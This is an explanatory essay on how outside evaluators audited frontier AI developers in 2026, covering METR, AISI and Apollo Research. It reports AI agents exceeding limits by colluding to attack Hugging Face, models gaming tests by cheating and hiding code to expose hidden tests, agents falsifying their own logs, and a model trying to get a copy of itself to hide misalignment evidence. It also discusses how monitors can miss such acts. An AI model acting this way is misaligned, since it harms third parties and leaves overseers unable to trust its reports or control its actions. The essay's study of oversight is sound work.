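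Inexpensive outside checks exist for released products, such as Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA and Indicator's audit of AI labels. Open-weight models allow the most independent testing, because a tester can run them without the developer watching. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can change it at any time and may be able to tell which accounts belong to testers. Outsiders have no independent access to models that a company uses only internally, or to the way it trained a model.

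The effect of penalties is harder to judge. A developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. If hiding a fault saved a company $100 million and outsiders had a 50% chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million for concealment to lose money on average. If they had a 5% chance, it would have to exceed $2 billion. Weak outside checks therefore make penalties less effective, and a harm could be too large for the company to pay for.

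NHTSA can also learn from failures, which may not be possible with the worst AI risks. A bad brake design shows up in complaints and crashes, and a recall then protects most of the car's owners. Inventing citations is a similar fault in a chatbot, and the developer could reasonably self-certify the product if users and journalists kept checking it. If a thief copied the weights of a dangerous model, or someone used it to make a weapon, a recall would come too late.

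## What have outside evaluators found, and did developers act?

Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine their internal records several times in 2026, and readers can compare the resulting reports with what each company had said about itself. In most cases, the outsiders accepted part of the company's account and corrected another part. It is harder to establish whether the companies then acted.

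### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments since at least 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

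Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job.

Anthropic seems to have responded by revising the document. METR based its updated review on changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the original review instead. In March, METR had similarly reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public text to match the later one. A better-argued risk report is useful, but revising it doesn't change the model or its safeguards.

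Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, did address acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold based on doubling. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

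METR read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

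The public statement was accurate, but someone who read only that version could have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have shown this. Sponsored drug trials have a similar bias, some of which comes from how researchers word their conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

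METR published a much larger study on the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

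Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The main public evidence on whether progress had accelerated is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. On this evidence alone, a sceptic could argue that progress had barely accelerated.

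METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could publish only a list of what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

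Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. His agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than an admission of a clear fault would be, because a company preparing to sell shares may not mind a finding that its products are improving quickly.

METR clearly learned from the access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that scores for unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that METR had not expected substantial acceleration. METR had identified the right question in the spring, but Anthropic had the data needed to answer it.

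In the week METR published, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It is hard to tell how much METR contributed to this change, because Anthropic had the underlying figures all along.

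### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, it said one of its internal models had helped compromise the company's systems. Shivam (2026) reported that the incident later proved considerably more complicated. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of how the agents had behaved and why.

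Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The analysis covered a week's events and used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied. That is nearly six times the cost of the road tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars.

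According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to copy its answers.

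The transcripts also gave evidence about what the agents knew. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most continued. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff, and none did. Investigators could not have ruled out an honest misunderstanding of the task if they had only a record of which systems the agents entered.

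Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a problem for any auditor, inside or outside the company, who assumes that an agent's log accurately records what it did.

Exactly how much of this went beyond OpenAI's own account is unclear. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits the outside report with new details about how the agents communicated. But OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, and both used OpenAI's data. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

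The outside evaluators needed repeated help to get the facts right. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent. Although OpenAI cooperated throughout, the report would have been worse if they had made only the planned visit.

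Another weakness was that a small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data. As Hall and Thompson note, METR also warned that it had not guarded against possible deception by the AI models that helped it read the transcripts.

The investigation also excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's planned remedies. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it now examined agents' reasoning much more closely and kept a closer watch on their tool use and actions. The outside report offers no evidence on whether these changes were adequate.

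In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood found gaps in the system that OpenAI used until 21 July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its October 2026 post *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The company also says it has patched the gaps that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

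### Cheating on hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether models follow the rules in its tests of hacking skill. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system, and the rules limit how it may do so. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, and AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut.

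An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions and flagged the cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cheating cases that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. AISI ran each of the five models 475 times. The percentages in the table come from *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The ranges are standard 95% margins of error for samples of that size.

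| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11–17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5–10% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the ranges for neighbouring models overlap so much that their order means little. Repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results, so the true ranges are probably wider. Because the monitor may have missed some cheating, AISI treats all the figures as minimums.

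AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models, when asked about their behaviour, did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. The models often cheated without discussing it, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

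OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported rule-breaking by their own models. AISI compared the two competitors' models on the same tasks, using one definition of cheating. Neither company could have made this comparison as credibly. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suggested that the way a company trains its models matters, which gives developers something to work on. AISI's account doesn't mention any change that either company made as a result.

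### Confirmations and missed faults

Some outside work has supported Anthropic's account. METR agreed with the company's overall judgment of the risk from automated research in both May and November, and its larger, eleven-week study found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. METR also examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. This evaluation is weaker support than the larger study because METR relied on ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could edit the text.

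The amount of evidence behind a review affects both what it can find and how much a favourable verdict is worth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had little chance of learning what the report left out.

Anthropic itself disclosed a serious fault in its safeguards. Its August report revealed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered conversations with contractors for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web covered the fault in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports during and shortly after that period, but they had little chance of catching the fault because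 they dealt with sabotage and automated research, and an outside review of one danger provides almost no information about the others.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that it retroactively gave one category of chemical and biological risk a worse rating. Neither Anthropic nor the outsiders had looked where the gap was. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the fault once it knew, because few people outside the company could have found it.

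Outside evaluators also make mistakes. One of AISI's hacking tasks was impossible because the institute had misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage or leaked information. The error resembles the misconfiguration in Anthropic's exercises with Irregular, and suggests that moving a test to a government institute doesn't remove this kind of risk.

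Deliberate choices in designing a test can also create risks. In the exercise where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had left internet access open and safeguards off to find out what the models could do. This made the test a better guide to what a capable attacker could do, but it also increased the danger to people outside the test. AISI has said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

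A fault in a test can also go unnoticed until someone rechecks the records. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search its past evaluations for cheating. If a model had passed an old test by cheating, CAISI would have overestimated the model's skill. According to AISI, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol also significantly affected METR's evaluation of that model. Both evaluators' first results could be wrong even though neither had a reason to favour the developer.

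### How often companies respond in public

These cases involve a few prominent evaluators and two companies, so they can't show how developers usually respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined a much larger set in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

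The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse. A finding counted as adverse if it rested on empirical evidence, concerned a model or developer that readers could identify, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks makes it harder for a company to object that the researchers invented the standard, although it could still dispute how they applied it.

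Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

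The study recorded no response to 154 of the 179 serious findings (86%), but companies may have fixed some of those problems. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives dangerous advice about chemicals. The study records no response if the developer fixes the problem without telling anyone, or if it retrains the model and says only that the new version is safer. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. The study cannot distinguish that situation from one in which they fixed none of the 154.

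Companies may have good reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed account of a fix can help an attacker, and a developer may have found the same fault before the outsider did. Developers also had little time to respond to the latest findings before the study appeared. But the definition of a response doesn't require outside confirmation that the mitigation worked, so some of the 25 may have been less effective than they looked.

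METR and Redwood's exercise at OpenAI came too late for the study, but it illustrates the study's rules. OpenAI's patches would probably count if the company publicly described them and credited the exercise. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress probably would not count, because meeting a threshold is not itself a mitigation. A revised risk report probably would not count either, for the same reason.

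I would therefore treat the 86% as a measure of how rarely the public can trace a repair to an outside finding.

An undisclosed fix can still make a model safer, but customers can't take it into account and the next evaluator doesn't know to test it.

Governments seldom required developers to act. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Under such procedures, a company could still dispute an evaluator's finding but would have to respond to it.

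## What are outside evaluators allowed to see and publish?

METR could show that Anthropic's public risk report was more reassuring than the private version only because Anthropic gave it both. Developers negotiate this access separately with each evaluator, and the contract often also specifies what the evaluator may publish. Even a skilled and honest evaluator could reach quite different conclusions about the same model under different terms.

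### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with an ordinary account can test a product as its customers use it. This is enough to find invented citations or rerun a benchmark, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. But ordinary access is a poor way to measure dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a water treatment plant, the evaluator can't tell whether the model has the knowledge.

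Testing a version of the model without safeguards removes much of this doubt, because that version will usually attempt the task. Some evaluators also get the raw chain of thought, which can show that a model identified the task as a test or its own action as against the rules. This evidence is incomplete, since the models in AISI's hacking tests often cheated without discussing it.

Evaluators also need time to design new tests and rerun the ones that go wrong. Some have had less than a week with a model before its release, and others more than 20 working days. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, even established evaluators such as METR and the US government's CAISI lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

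Internal documents let an evaluator assess the company as well as the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer shared its most capable internal model and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. An evaluator working from documents can judge whether a monitoring system would be adequate as described, but not whether the company runs it that way.

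Evaluators can use training checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, to find out when a behaviour began. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, has studied this through its work with OpenAI. It found that over the course of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, models could increasingly favour what the grader wanted over what the user had asked for. A test of the finished model might detect that preference but would not show whether this training had caused it.

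Working inside the company also gives evaluators access to the people who know what the records mean. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said. METR's experience at OpenAI supports this. Its investigators needed three visits to learn that a word in the Hugging Face records was an agent's name.

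### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it depends on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice |
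| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, with a full range of systems and processes open to examination | More confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception by the company | Ruling out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

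An evaluator with only a public account would probably fall short of AAL-1. The best evaluations at that level typically involve access to the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model without safeguards, and some internal documents. Reaching a higher level requires access to checkpoints, training records and interviews, but that access isn't sufficient. For example, a team that spent months inside a company studying one training run could learn a great deal about that run and almost nothing about how well the company protects its models from theft.

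The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4 matters most if a developer is dishonest. Suppose a company gives an auditor the logs from nine of its ten computing clusters and says they are complete. The auditor might analyse them perfectly and still miss whatever happened on the tenth. Nobody yet has a practical way to rule this out, so every current audit assumes some good faith by the company.

Brundage and colleagues, like Kalkar and colleagues, want findings to lapse when a system changes, which can happen within days. They would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated monitoring of what changes quickly.

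### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with unusually deep access for a pre-release test. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. It also gave METR instructions for using its coding tool, Codex, along with updated answers to questions about its practices.

METR nevertheless could not get a dependable estimate of the model's time horizon at 50% reliability. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests its program had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

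| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheats has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

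The treatment of reward hacking changed METR's estimate by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4 and more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. More access to the model would not have removed this problem, though better tasks might have.

METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a reader who distrusts OpenAI's scores has less reason to accept it than they would expect from an "independent external evaluation".

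METR also worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that they would check for confidential material and not judge its conclusions about risk. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

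METR's openness about these terms makes the post more credible, but it doesn't help readers judge evaluations that were never published. If a developer had used the same right to block a damaging conclusion, the public might never have learned of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour in rather obvious ways, and OpenAI had itself noticed and reported incidents. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

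This is plausible, since one of the incidents OpenAI reported involved a model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. As with Google's training run, an evaluator who saw only the final model would have trouble telling real improvement from better concealment. METR thought evaluators couldn't settle this in the usual pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

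### Why evaluators want to work inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case for such access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release. By then, the company may have used the model internally for a long time. A misaligned model could do serious harm during that period, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Apollo noted that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint would have been too late to catch it.

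An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff, could also check whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published on 1 October, lists four claims that a developer should be able to support about scheming, in which an AI covertly works against its developers. The claims are that training did not reward scheming, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

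The claim about detection supports the others. Suppose a model attempted subversion five times during internal use. If monitors had an 80% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of missing all five would be about one in 3,000. If they had only a 10% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all five would be 59%. An evaluator who found no attempts in the company's records would therefore learn little unless they also tested the monitors.

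A developer might object that this work would expose its most valuable secrets. Apollo Research answers that an outsider can review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. This compromise is reasonable, but it produces the kind of report that Buck calls evidence-laundering. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than an outsider can, but argues that outsiders can specialise in studying scheming and apply what they learn at several companies. That requires more than one company to give them access.

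### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He proposed using embedded evaluators to verify a slowdown. Krywko reported that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable.

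Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, described a plan built around safety cases, structured arguments that a company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up and whether staff had kept to the conditions. They would also attack the safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning some inside knowledge of how those safeguards work. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

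Apollo Research welcomed the companies' promises, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published many of the terms of their agreements. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and two accounts of Apollo's terms: Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

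| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their developers in training, tests or internal use, and whether monitors would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Contact with employees | Approved employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | No arrangement in the announced terms |
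| Facts learned in conversation | Apollo can publish them if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo establishes them independently | No arrangement in the announced terms |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publication | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

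METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the company's monitors.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement is closest to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation.

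The rule on company attestation limits how Apollo can use interviews. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the fact, subject to redaction. If it can't find the gap, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement that the engineer was right. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused and explain how the refusal limited the assessment.

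Such a rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken. But interviews are most valuable for facts that nobody wrote down, which Apollo would find hardest to establish independently. The right to disclose a refusal is therefore important. Readers would know that the report had a gap and roughly where, even though they wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. It can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. If Transluce can't resolve a disagreement with OpenAI's staff, it can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

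The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend on safety grounds. OpenAI will give Transluce access to at least one such model, and some of the worst behaviour OpenAI disclosed in 2026 came from models it had not released. If Transluce found a similar problem, the committee would hear of it but the public would not. OpenAI may have commercial reasons for keeping unreleased models secret, but a short delay in publication would protect many of those secrets and still let the public see the results.

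Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. A company could show its most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises, or have an AI summarise material that no outsider should read. The full report could go to the board and, in some cases, to a regulator. These measures would help an auditor reach a sound conclusion, but the public would still see only part of the reasoning.

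### Was this "employee-like" access?

OpenAI's pilot does not give evaluators the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees would struggle to do their jobs if they could talk only to approved colleagues and could not use Slack.

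Slack messages would be especially useful for finding things an evaluator hadn't thought to ask about. They might show, for example, that two engineers had doubts about a training run that formal safety documents record only as approved. Messages also contain personal and commercial information unrelated to safety, so unrestricted access would be a large request, but OpenAI could still have let evaluators search selected channels.

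OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and that the attestation process let assessors use what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

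Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable evaluators, but thought it had retreated from the September promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz considered this plausible, and the accord is worded loosely enough that OpenAI could meet it while breaking the more specific September promise.

In early December, the dispute shifted to whether OpenAI was honouring even the access it had offered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company intended to give. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions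 while discussions were ongoing.

Chen's reply leaves room for OpenAI to widen access later, and a staged start could be sensible. But OpenAI's November announcement promised Apollo access to selected models and checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour in the first stage. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI has offered less than that. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already considered the original terms inadequate for a credible embedded evaluation.

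An evaluator who sees only one part of one training run might be able to tell whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether models had attempted subversion in months of internal use or whether the company's monitors would have noticed. The evaluator could still publish a useful report by limiting its conclusions to what they had seen. But OpenAI or its customers might then wrongly cite the report as evidence that OpenAI's models in general are aligned.

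The episode also shows the value of leaving evaluators free to complain. Apollo objected publicly, so readers learned something about the audit before any report existed. In the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, readers learned about the restrictions only from the finished post.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators who can speak to employees still need those employees to feel free to answer. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whose work overlapped closely with what outside evaluators examine. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni was also involved, and Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

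The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News also covered the company's defence in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

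The three gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the working norms of the time and denied being the source of a press leak. They feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, they argued, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

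These accounts disagree about the researchers' conduct, but the dismissals could hinder outside evaluation even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason for them. Other employees may have been frightened if they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. An engineer who is unsure of the rules may answer METR's questions briefly and volunteer nothing.

A list of approved contacts might reassure the people on it, because they know that OpenAI permits the conversation. It offers less reassurance to an employee who is not on the list and has noticed a problem. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI has to learn that the employee has approached Apollo before a substantive conversation can begin. Someone worried about losing their job might not approach Apollo at all.

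### Limits that remain inside the company

Chiodo wants auditors to have access to staff but worries that working beside them every day will make it difficult to criticise them. Auditors would get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday night and almost become friends with the people they work beside. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

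Neither offered evidence from embedded AI evaluators, and the practice is too new for there to be much. But the concern is reasonable, and ordinary rules about money would not address it, since an evaluator who accepts no payment can still want to be liked. Transluce's six weeks allow less time to form friendships than a permanent post would, but also less time to understand the company. Evaluators might preserve some distance by rotating the staff who work inside the company and having colleagues outside write the final report. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also cover them.

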